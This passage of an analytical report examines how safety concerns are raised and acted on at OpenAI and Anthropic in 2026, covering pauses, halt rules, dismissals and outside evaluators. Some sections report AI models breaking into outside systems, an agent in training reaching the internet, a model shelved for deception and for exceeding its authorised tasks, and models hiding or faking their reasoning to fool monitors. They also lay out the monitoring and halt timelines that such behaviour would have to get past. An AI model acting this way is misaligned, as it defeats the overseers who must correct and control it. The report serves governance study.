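| Default | Halt development at the Critical level until safeguard standards exist; no automatic pause for a staff concern | Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing |
| Independent check | A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them | Seven developers scored 0% for internal audit |

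Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were not credited with an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored highly on this measure, and Microsoft mentioned a related role without describing it in detail. An officer whose main job is risk gives staff an obvious person to approach who is not also responsible for the launch. However, an officer without the authority to delay a release would be in much the same position as the SAG.

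The developers could improve a lot by copying one another. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54 percent overall, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where the best practices combined would score 75 percent and the median was 20 percent. They suggest this may be because companies can take governance practices from older industries, whereas some methods of analysing AI risk do not exist yet. A company does not seem to need a research breakthrough to name a decision owner or set a date for a reply.

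Companies already copy parts of each other's documents. OpenAI notes in footnotes to its Preparedness Framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for which dangers to track. Imitation can also lower standards. OpenAI allows itself to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection, provided it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. For an employee, this means a concern serious enough to hold up a model might no longer do so after a competitor's launch.

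These scores are a poor guide to whether employees at a given company speak up. The governance score includes risk culture, but the researchers assessed what companies had written and acknowledge that practice may differ. They also scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and the scoring required judgement. The ratings came out a month before OpenAI's current Raising Concerns Policy, but they cover safety frameworks, so even a much better staff policy in a separate document might not have changed them.

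A survey of staff would be more informative. An AI company could ask staff whether they feel safe to speak up and whether they trust the organisation to act, as the NHS staff survey does, and also whether they know which channel to use. The survey of frontier AI staff that Ganz and Koch cite found little confidence in the government's ability to act on concerns, which is different from trust in an employer's own channel. Neither OpenAI's policy nor its announcement of the policy states how many safety concerns Compliance received, how long reviews took, or how many concerns reached the board committee.

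Outside assessors may soon be able to check how OpenAI's procedure for safety concerns works in practice. On 16 November 2026, five weeks after dismissing three safety researchers, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, under which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce are to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The document includes protocols for discussions with employees and for resolving disputes. An assessor who can talk to staff in private could ask a sample of them what they would do with a serious doubt about a model, then compare their answers with the written procedure. With Compliance's permission, the assessor could also check how many of the last 20 safety concerns reached the decision-maker before the decision took effect.

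## Pauses and a withheld release at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI announced pauses in some of its most advanced work in August 2026, paused again in September, and withheld a model it had planned to release in October. Anthropic then delayed training its next model. The companies gave test results, incidents and a wish for higher standards as their reasons, and no public account links any of these decisions to an employee's warning. Employees may still have given warnings, since they run the tests and investigate the incidents, and a company may find it easier to publish a test result than an employee's objection.

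| Date in 2026 | What stopped | For how long | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August (announced) | OpenAI's work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | Until the work met the rules | Test results and expert assessments |
| 18 August (announced) | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | The July incident, Astra's results and rapid research progress |
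| 18 August (announced) | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | No end date given | The same |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days | A model in training had reached the internet |
| 28 September (reported) | Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | A successor came out in mid-November | Results in alignment tests |
| 30 November (announced) | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment |

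### OpenAI's August pauses

In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI immediately paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored code execution under tighter restrictions, then reviewed the remaining work case by case before letting it resume.

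The decision announced on 7 August concerned Astra, a model that had no part in the July incident. The night before, OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity for Astra. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited several days of internal evaluations and "expert assessments", but did not say whether the experts worked for the company.

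OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This decision has the clearest link between evidence and action of any in the table, because OpenAI set the threshold before it had the test result.

The two-week pause in reinforcement learning is harder to explain. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them with simulated attacks and extend its monitoring. It cited the July incident, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its own research, but did not say how much each mattered or who made the decision. Axios reported that OpenAI also told reporters the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. OpenAI's only written comment on the cost was that meeting the new security standards had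 caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI's two-week pause seems to have begun before Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that failed to slow down, and before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI described the pause as if it were already over, which would mean it began by 4 August. TechSpot pointed out that Sanders made his threat just over a week before the announcement. The threat may have affected what OpenAI announced, and Astra's results may explain why the largest run stayed on hold.

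An earlier, smaller pause may have started with staff observations. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, OpenAI describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways existing tests had not covered, and OpenAI paused access to it. Before restoring limited access, the company built new tests from those failures, monitored the model's actions over whole tasks and gave users more control. OpenAI does not specify whether an employee or an automated monitor noticed the failures first.

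Better evidence about what staff knew could come from outside the company. After the July incident, OpenAI answered questions from House Democrats but withheld its logs, which Representative Greg Casar called deeply concerning, according to The Next Web (2026). On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The suit came after all of OpenAI's pauses, so it cannot have caused them. But it gives the state a strong reason to look for written internal warnings from before July, which would help show that the danger was foreseeable.

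### September's incident and the halt rules

On 20 September, an AI agent in training sent a question to an outside chatbot, although its environment should have had no such access to the internet. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the work stopped after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while it investigated and added two independent barriers. OpenAI described the pause as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

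In this case, OpenAI has clearly documented an incident as the cause. But a rule it announced in August should probably have stopped the agent much sooner. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In August, the rule covered reinforcement learning and evaluations that used tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, OpenAI extended monitoring to all uses involving tools.

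The rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, so work stops if the evidence is unclear. Before the Challenger launch, that burden fell on the Thiokol engineers arguing against the launch. OpenAI has not specified which of the three teams decides if they disagree.

If the responders had followed the rule in September, the agent's work would have stopped within about 48 minutes: 15 to detect the behaviour, three before a person looked and 30 to judge it. It continued for about three times as long. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) lists an alert that did not lead to the expected stop among OpenAI's reasons for revising its procedures, and this appears to be the September alert. The responders may have been slow to decide, or decided quickly and then struggled to stop the work.

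Control Room, a system that OpenAI announced in November, addresses only the second problem. It tracks research jobs that use a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026) explains how. The monitoring system sends Control Room the number of the job to stop. When the job next asks to use the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. This works even if the researcher who wrote the job included no way to stop it. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions for a short time. If Control Room fails, the model's output also stops.

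The 35 seconds start only after someone decides to order a halt. Before that, OpenAI's target is to issue an alert within 30 minutes, and responders then have another 30 minutes. Even if everyone met these deadlines, a halt could come just over an hour after the first sign of trouble, and nearly all of that time would pass before the decision. For some dangers, OpenAI no longer waits for a human to decide. Monitors can pause a job directly when the risk is high enough, and a job stops automatically if they detect that a frontier model in research has reached the internet. If September's incident happened again and detection took as long as it did then, the agent's work should stop after about 16 minutes.

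### Staff concerns, safety cases and stage reviews

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a rule that work stops when an employee raises a concern. There are sensible reasons to treat employee concerns differently from alerts. An alert usually points to one job, whose logs the responders can read, and stopping that job wastes little. A concern that a model's safeguards are too weak might take weeks to check and delay an entire release.

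But some concerns are as specific as an alert. An engineer might notice that a job is sending data somewhere it shouldn't and that the monitors have missed it. OpenAI could let any employee page the same three teams and start the same 30-minute clock. Most false alarms would delay one job by half an hour or less, because the responders could clear them before they had to stop anything.

OpenAI's proposed safety cases could help staff more. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them. If OpenAI adopts the documentation requirement it proposed in September for frontier training runs, an employee who finds a serious error in the documentation will weaken the case for going ahead without having to prove that the run is dangerous. However, OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".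 Executives could read a flawed safety case and approve it anyway unless the eventual framework requires an answer to each objection before the run continues.

In November, OpenAI described reviews that take place before staff use a model and again before its release. Work waits for these reviews, and if the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

The first review, before employees start using a model, could matter more to staff than the one before public release. Once employees are using the model, it can reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and internal systems, so a concern about its behaviour is most useful before then. The reviews test the model and its safeguards, but OpenAI has announced no requirement that reviewers answer outstanding staff concerns before approving internal use or public release.

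OpenAI's policy on disclosing incidents gives employees a more definite role. 日本時事新聞 reports that any employee can propose making an incident public, and that if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The policy covers only incidents that have already happened, but OpenAI could use the same arrangement for proposals to stop a training run.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during OpenAI's 11-day pause, news emerged that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. The overlap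 in dates does not show that the pause and the withheld release had the same cause.

The documented reason for withholding the release is a test result. Jain explained the decision, but it is unclear whether she made it or whether any employee had argued for or against the release. It is also unclear how much the decision hurt OpenAI, though the company went without a planned product until GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. By then, OpenAI may have fixed the fault or accepted a lower score. Comparing the two models' results on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed would help show which it did.

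### What staff told Axios

Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, 24 November) that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. People with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several employees felt that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

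The sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it to satisfy monitors. OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on that written reasoning, although it also examines the model's actions and internal activity. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged the risk in August and said the company had designed its training to minimise it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If a model fooled the monitors, there would be no alert to start the 30-minute clock in the halt rules, and the company would depend on an employee noticing the danger.

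An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security.

The sources' anonymity makes their accounts hard to weigh, though it is understandable, since OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers in October over their handling of sensitive information. Mills does not say how many of the sources are current employees or how many come from each company. The article establishes that the fear exists and that both companies know about it. It does not describe anyone taking a specific concern to a decision owner or the answer they received, so it can't show where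 in either company such warnings stop.

### Anthropic's training delay

Six days later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The company would use the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights against theft.

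Anthropic's spokesperson had already mentioned a delay to Mills. If it was this one, as seems likely, the Axios article did not cause it, though the same worries inside the company might have contributed. Amodei wrote that the delay was not due to any incident, or to a credible concern that one had occurred. An employee may still have warned that security was too weak for the next model, which would fit his explanation well. He wrote "we" throughout and did not name the people who made the decision.

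The delay also seems to have been a judgement rather than the result of a fixed rule. Anthropic had once agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but softened that language in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. Anthropic may still have believed this in November, since Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard for the next model rather than to anything a current model had done.

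*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to projects including alignment. Even if they stayed only six weeks, that would amount to more than 11 years of one person's work. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Investors did not seem alarmed, as the company's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), though one morning's trading is weak evidence of the long-term cost.

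### How much the delay achieves

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models the pace of AI development, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that the forecasters think the true figure is slightly higher. Each day gained would require two to three weeks of delay at Anthropic. The effect is small because the company's other research continues while the training run is on hold.

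A separate measure could slow progress more. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland's group predicts that if Anthropic kept doing this as AI took over more of the research, the median delay would be about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and about four weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Olle Häggström considers even this far too little. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour when the only safe choice is to stop.

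In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave another reason for doubt. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, research that continues through a six-week delay would produce about as much progress as 12 weeks did before. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A company that underestimates its pace may also overestimate how much a short delay improves safety. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders cannot fully check METR's estimate.

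Amodei argues for a delay rather than a full stop partly because of competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the technology's benefits. He believes developers can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. He also argues that other companies copy responsible practices to attract staff and customers. He considers a six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

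The forecast and Amodei's argument are about different things. Lifland's group asked how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive, whereas Anthropic says it wanted time to secure and align the model before training it. A six-week pause could be well worthwhile if it prevented a theft of the model's weights, even if capabilities arrived only three days later. It would achieve much less if Anthropic had no plans to start training in November anyway. A reader of StanislavKrym's post raised this possibility, suggesting that Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work.

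Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. These evaluators could check the original schedule and ask what security and alignment standard the model has to meet in January, who will judge whether it does, and whether any employee thinks it doesn't.

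## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases. Outside evaluators learn much of what they know about an AI company from its staff, who have to judge how much they may share. A dispute over this judgment may have led to at least one of the dismissals.

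### The two accounts

OpenAI has described the misconduct only in general terms. In a 9 October statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, it said a thorough investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

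A spokesperson also told TechCrunch that there had been a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had violated and how the company protects employees who raise safety concerns.

The researchers replied on 8 October with a four-page letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond "the mandates of our jobs". Each also posted an explanation on X.

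| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |
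| Balesni | None stated in the letter | He was working with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable, with senior support, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them |

On 1 September The Information had published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make the model less monitorable, meaning that people would find it harder to check its reasoning for signs of trouble. The three researchers denied leaking the story and wrote that it had undermined their own work on limits for such techniques. They also mentioned a rumour about a board-level memo, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

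The two accounts agree on some of the facts. Wang agrees that she opened the email, and Korbak agrees that he was in close contact with METR. They dispute whether this broke any rule and whether it was the real reason for their dismissal. The pattern OpenAI refers to may also include conduct that the researchers have not mentioned.

METR's role in the dismissals is less clear. Korbak says that OpenAI gave him the reason orally, not in writing. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to its communication with METR. But the spokesperson's statement that the misconduct went "beyond" sharing information with an outside evaluation group suggested that such sharing was part of the complaint.

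### What outsiders cannot establish

Outsiders don't know what information OpenAI thinks the three researchers mishandled, which rules applied, or how the company has treated other employees who did similar things. Its treatment of other employees would be the most useful to know. The company's explanation would be much more credible if it had also dismissed people who shared as much with evaluators but never criticised OpenAI, and would look weak if those people had kept their jobs.

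In 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. This shows that OpenAI sometimes treats leaks as grounds for dismissal, but both men had also worked on safety, so their case doesn't provide the missing comparison with staff who hadn't.

The timing gives some reason to suspect that OpenAI dismissed the three for their views. According to a CNBC report that Bot Mutiny cites, all three had posted on X in September, calling for AI companies to slow down or highlighting safety concerns. However, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on pacing AI development, and nobody has reported a general purge of signatories. If OpenAI did punish the three for their views, it must have had another reason to pick them, such as their prominence or their contacts outside the company.

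None of the three describes a specific warning that led to their dismissal. Balesni claims more broadly that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Even if everything Korbak says happened to him is true, the cause could be unclear rules rather than retaliation. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, but routine technical conversations with an evaluator may not count as raising a concern. SB 53 might not have helped him either, since it does not list outside evaluators among the people to whom staff can safely report.

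METR could probably clarify some of this, because it knows what Korbak told it, but it does not appear to have commented publicly on the dismissals. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could do more by reading the internal evidence in private and publishing only its conclusion. As of 11 October, Bot Mutiny had found no report of an outside review.

### What colleagues learn from a dismissal

Employees deciding whether to speak up have to estimate the risk from what they have seen happen to others. A dismissal can raise that estimate even if it was fully justified. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that the company punishes critics. The employee thinks that a company of that kind would have a 50 percent chance of dismissing several outspoken safety researchers in a given year, and that a fair company would have a 10 percent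 chance of doing so for ordinary misconduct. After seeing such a dismissal, the employee should put the chance that the company punishes critics at

(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.10) ≈ 0.36

If the company could prove the misconduct, the dismissals would be much weaker evidence of how it treats critics, and the estimate could stay near 10 percent. But it often can't do so publicly, because publishing the evidence might reveal the secrets it accuses people of mishandling, expose private details about former staff, or weaken its position in a lawsuit. A company that dismissed people fairly may therefore issue much the same statement as one that was retaliating against them.

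The researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Wang warned on X that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Both statements come from people in a dispute with their former employer, and no published survey or count of concerns shows whether staff became quieter. The dismissals didn't silence everybody, since insiders spoke to Axios in November, but they insisted on anonymity, as frightened people would.

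Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, made a similar complaint before the dismissals. He told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff trying to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI, and blamed the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff over what was considered appropriate to publish. His complaint concerned research papers, whereas the 2026 letter is about everyday conversations, including those with evaluators.

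OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty without discussing the three cases. The researchers asked it to explain how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and OpenAI agreed with their recommendations in the memo it shared with TechCrunch. With a written rule, staff would know which conduct is safe even if they never learn what Korbak did. The rule would also protect OpenAI, because an employee who broke it could not easily claim that everybody had been working that way.

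### Ryan Beiermeister and adult mode

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in early January, when it dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, over alleged sexual discrimination, which she denies. She had opposed a planned mode for adult conversations in ChatGPT and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* relays these details from the Wall Street Journal.

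The sequence of events is suspicious but proves little. Executives often oppose product plans, so many who lose their jobs for unrelated reasons will have opposed one recently. An employer could also use a misconduct complaint as an excuse to dismiss someone. An outsider would need to know who made the complaint, when, and whether the people who judged it had a stake in the product.

The fate of adult mode cannot show why OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister. The company could abandon the product because her objections were sound and still have dismissed her for unrelated misconduct, or launch it after answering every objection and still have retaliated against her. Whether her warning was right, whether it received a fair decision and why she lost her job are separate questions.

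Her case adds a problem that a policy on outside evaluators would not solve. Colleagues who heard only that OpenAI had fired someone who opposed a product might become more cautious, but the company could hardly publish a discrimination file to reassure them. An investigator from outside the chain of command would help, particularly if the dismissed employee could see the allegations and respond to them.

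### Warnings from people who leave

Jacob Coxon, who had spent a combined three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave his warning by resigning from Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he posted on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

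Few internal reports could get that much attention. But nobody at Anthropic had to rule on Coxon's warning or reply to it, and neither company immediately responded to requests for comment. The warning was also very broad. Executives who hear that a particular test is missing can run it, but if they hear that the whole industry is reckless, they can only change strategy or disagree.

Some staff who resign raise more specific objections. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI in February 2026 and wrote in the New York Times that she objected to advertising in ChatGPT. According to Tech Brew, she feared that ad revenue would give the company strong incentives to break its promises about how it would handle ads. OpenAI could respond by letting outsiders check whether it keeps those promises.

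An employee who leaves no longer has to fear dismissal, but also loses access to the models and meetings that made the warning credible. Coxon can't easily find out whether Anthropic has since fixed the problems he saw, but the colleagues who agreed with him can, and they may be able to keep raising his concern inside the company. Members of the healthcare team that Satterstrom and colleagues followed did this with ideas from people who had left.

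### Six named cases

The AI Whistleblower Initiative has collected the stories of six named people who raised concerns at large technology companies. Only one worked at OpenAI, and none worked at Anthropic.

| Person and company | Concern | What AIWI says followed |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Agreements that barred departing staff from criticising the company | Public scrutiny of the agreements, and *A Right to Warn* |
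| Frances Haugen, Facebook | Harm from products that the company knew about and concealed | New online safety laws in the EU and Britain |
| Jack Poulson, Google | A censored search engine for China | The end of the project |
| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Safety, including self-driving technology | A recall of two million vehicles, to which his reports contributed |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft | An image generator that produced violent and sexualised pictures | Updated safety features, though the product stayed on the market |
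| Timnit Gebru, Google | Suppression of research on AI risks | Changes to Google's work on AI ethics |

AIWI found that all six raised their concerns internally before taking them outside, and that some change at the company followed in every case. Poulson, for example, spent about a month asking for clarification inside Google before he resigned. The personal consequences were sometimes severe. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI equity, 85 percent of his family's net worth, by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed.

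These cases are good evidence against the idea that whistleblowers go to the press before giving their employer a chance, but they don't reliably show how often speaking up works. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, six of them named, using only public sources. There is usually no public record when a manager fixes a problem after a quiet conversation or when an employee gives up after a refusal.

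Suppose that 1,000 employees raise concerns and managers deal with 600 of them properly. Of the other 400, 380 drop the matter and 20 go public, six of whom attract enough attention to force a change. Internal channels then worked for 60 percent of the concerns, going public worked for 30 percent of those who tried it, and only 1.5 percent of the neglected concerns led to any change. But a collection of the six best-known stories would include only cases in which internal channels failed and publicity worked.

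The cause of a change is also often hard to establish. AIWI credits Kokotajlo's case with influencing SB 53 in one passage but says in another that the direct link is unknown. It asked the six people for feedback but did not contact the companies to corroborate its information. A company may have had several reasons to cancel a project or change a product, and would be the best source on which ones mattered.

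AIWI also found 16 cases from March 2025 to February 2026 in which insiders spoke to journalists anonymously. Six involved OpenAI and five involved xAI. In one of the OpenAI cases, insiders said the company's security team used a custom version of ChatGPT to compare leaked stories with internal messages and documents and identify who had access to the information. Security teams normally investigate leaks, but an employee who knows about such a tool has good reason to doubt that an anonymous warning will stay anonymous.

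### Outside evaluators as a second route

An employee who doubts the internal channel and doesn't want to go to the press could take a concern to an outside evaluator working inside the company. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose that developers give independent evaluators access to internal systems, documents and staff comparable to what an employee doing similar work would have. The evaluators would be there continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

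There are two limited precedents. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

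For what evaluators find, Charnock and colleagues recommend an escalation path with these levels:

1. A senior employee responsible for safety reviews the findings and oversees the company's response. The company makes this person formally accountable for both.
2. Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.
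3. As the practice matures, particularly serious or unresolved concerns go to a government body if the company's own governance has failed to address them.

Staff concerns could reach executives by the same path, because the evaluators would interview employees and might join their meetings and messaging channels. In the SB 53 example, the employee's anonymous report about a biological danger might give her away. If she told an embedded evaluator about the problem, the evaluator could ask for the test results, check them and present the danger as the evaluator's own finding. Executives would receive a claim that an independent expert had already examined, and they might never learn that an employee had raised it.

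Involving government only in exceptional cases makes sense for most technical disagreements, since the people at the first level can usually fix a problem fastest. But an employee should not have to wait for the evaluators to work through every level before using a legal right to contact the Attorney General. Each level would also need a deadline.

Evaluators have their own weaknesses as a channel, because they depend on the company for access, so they may hesitate to press an unwelcome concern, and they can only follow up what their agreement covers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how the group sent six people to OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them. Staff concerns about a sycophantic chatbot or a decision not to call the police would probably fall outside that remit. Apollo did secure the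 right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which should make it harder for OpenAI to restrict access unnoticed.

The dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their departure to end its work with METR or to narrow what evaluators could see. OpenAI kept METR as one of the four groups in the programme it announced on 16 November. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI used the departures to narrow access. Sam Altman had promised in September to give evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but agrees that the programme falls short of the pledge. Neither source links the shortfall to the dismissals, and OpenAI may have started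 small for ordinary security reasons.

### Protecting secrets without closing the route

OpenAI has a strong case for controlling what its staff tell outsiders. An outside evaluator may work with several competing developers, and a description of a weakness in OpenAI's monitoring could help an attacker, or a model trained on the description, exploit it. If every employee could decide alone which secrets to share for safety reasons, even a well-meaning mistake could do serious damage.

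Working on site reduces this risk, because evaluators can examine sensitive systems without taking copies away. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting the evaluators, keeping them apart from unrelated work, limiting what they take off site and imposing a waiting period before they can take certain other jobs. They also suggest supervising evaluators' activity, which would protect documents and code but could make the evaluators useless to a worried employee, who is unlikely to speak freely with a company representative in the room.

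A workable compromise would be to supervise access to systems and files but let staff talk to evaluators alone. Employees could discuss anything relevant to the assessment with a vetted evaluator on the premises, but documents could leave only with permission. The company could redact real secrets from a public report, but not findings that are merely embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues propose letting evaluators keep editorial control and disclose whether any redaction was material to their conclusions.

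Private conversations would still carry some risk, since an evaluator could remember a valuable idea and repeat it elsewhere. OpenAI already accepts a similar risk whenever a researcher leaves for a competitor. It could require employees to get clearance before sharing the most sensitive details, such as an unreleased model's architecture, as long as someone other than the employee's manager makes the decision quickly. If that person refuses, the employee should still be able to tell the evaluator that a safety concern exists and that the company is withholding the details, so that the evaluator can ask the board's committee for access.

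## Where the cases agree and differ

The two tables below compare the eight cases. SB 53 and OpenAI's procedure are sets of rules rather than events, so their rows list what the rules require. "Unknown" means the answer is not in any public account.

| Case | Who raised the concern | Path | Decision owner | Threshold for acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Thiokol's engineers | Thiokol's managers, then Marshall's | Aldrich and Moore, who never heard of it | None for joint temperature |
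| Hospital emergency teams | Usually a nurse | Straight to the team | The team | Fixed limits, or staff worry |
| GPT-4o update | Expert testers | To the people approving the launch | Unknown | None for testers' doubts |
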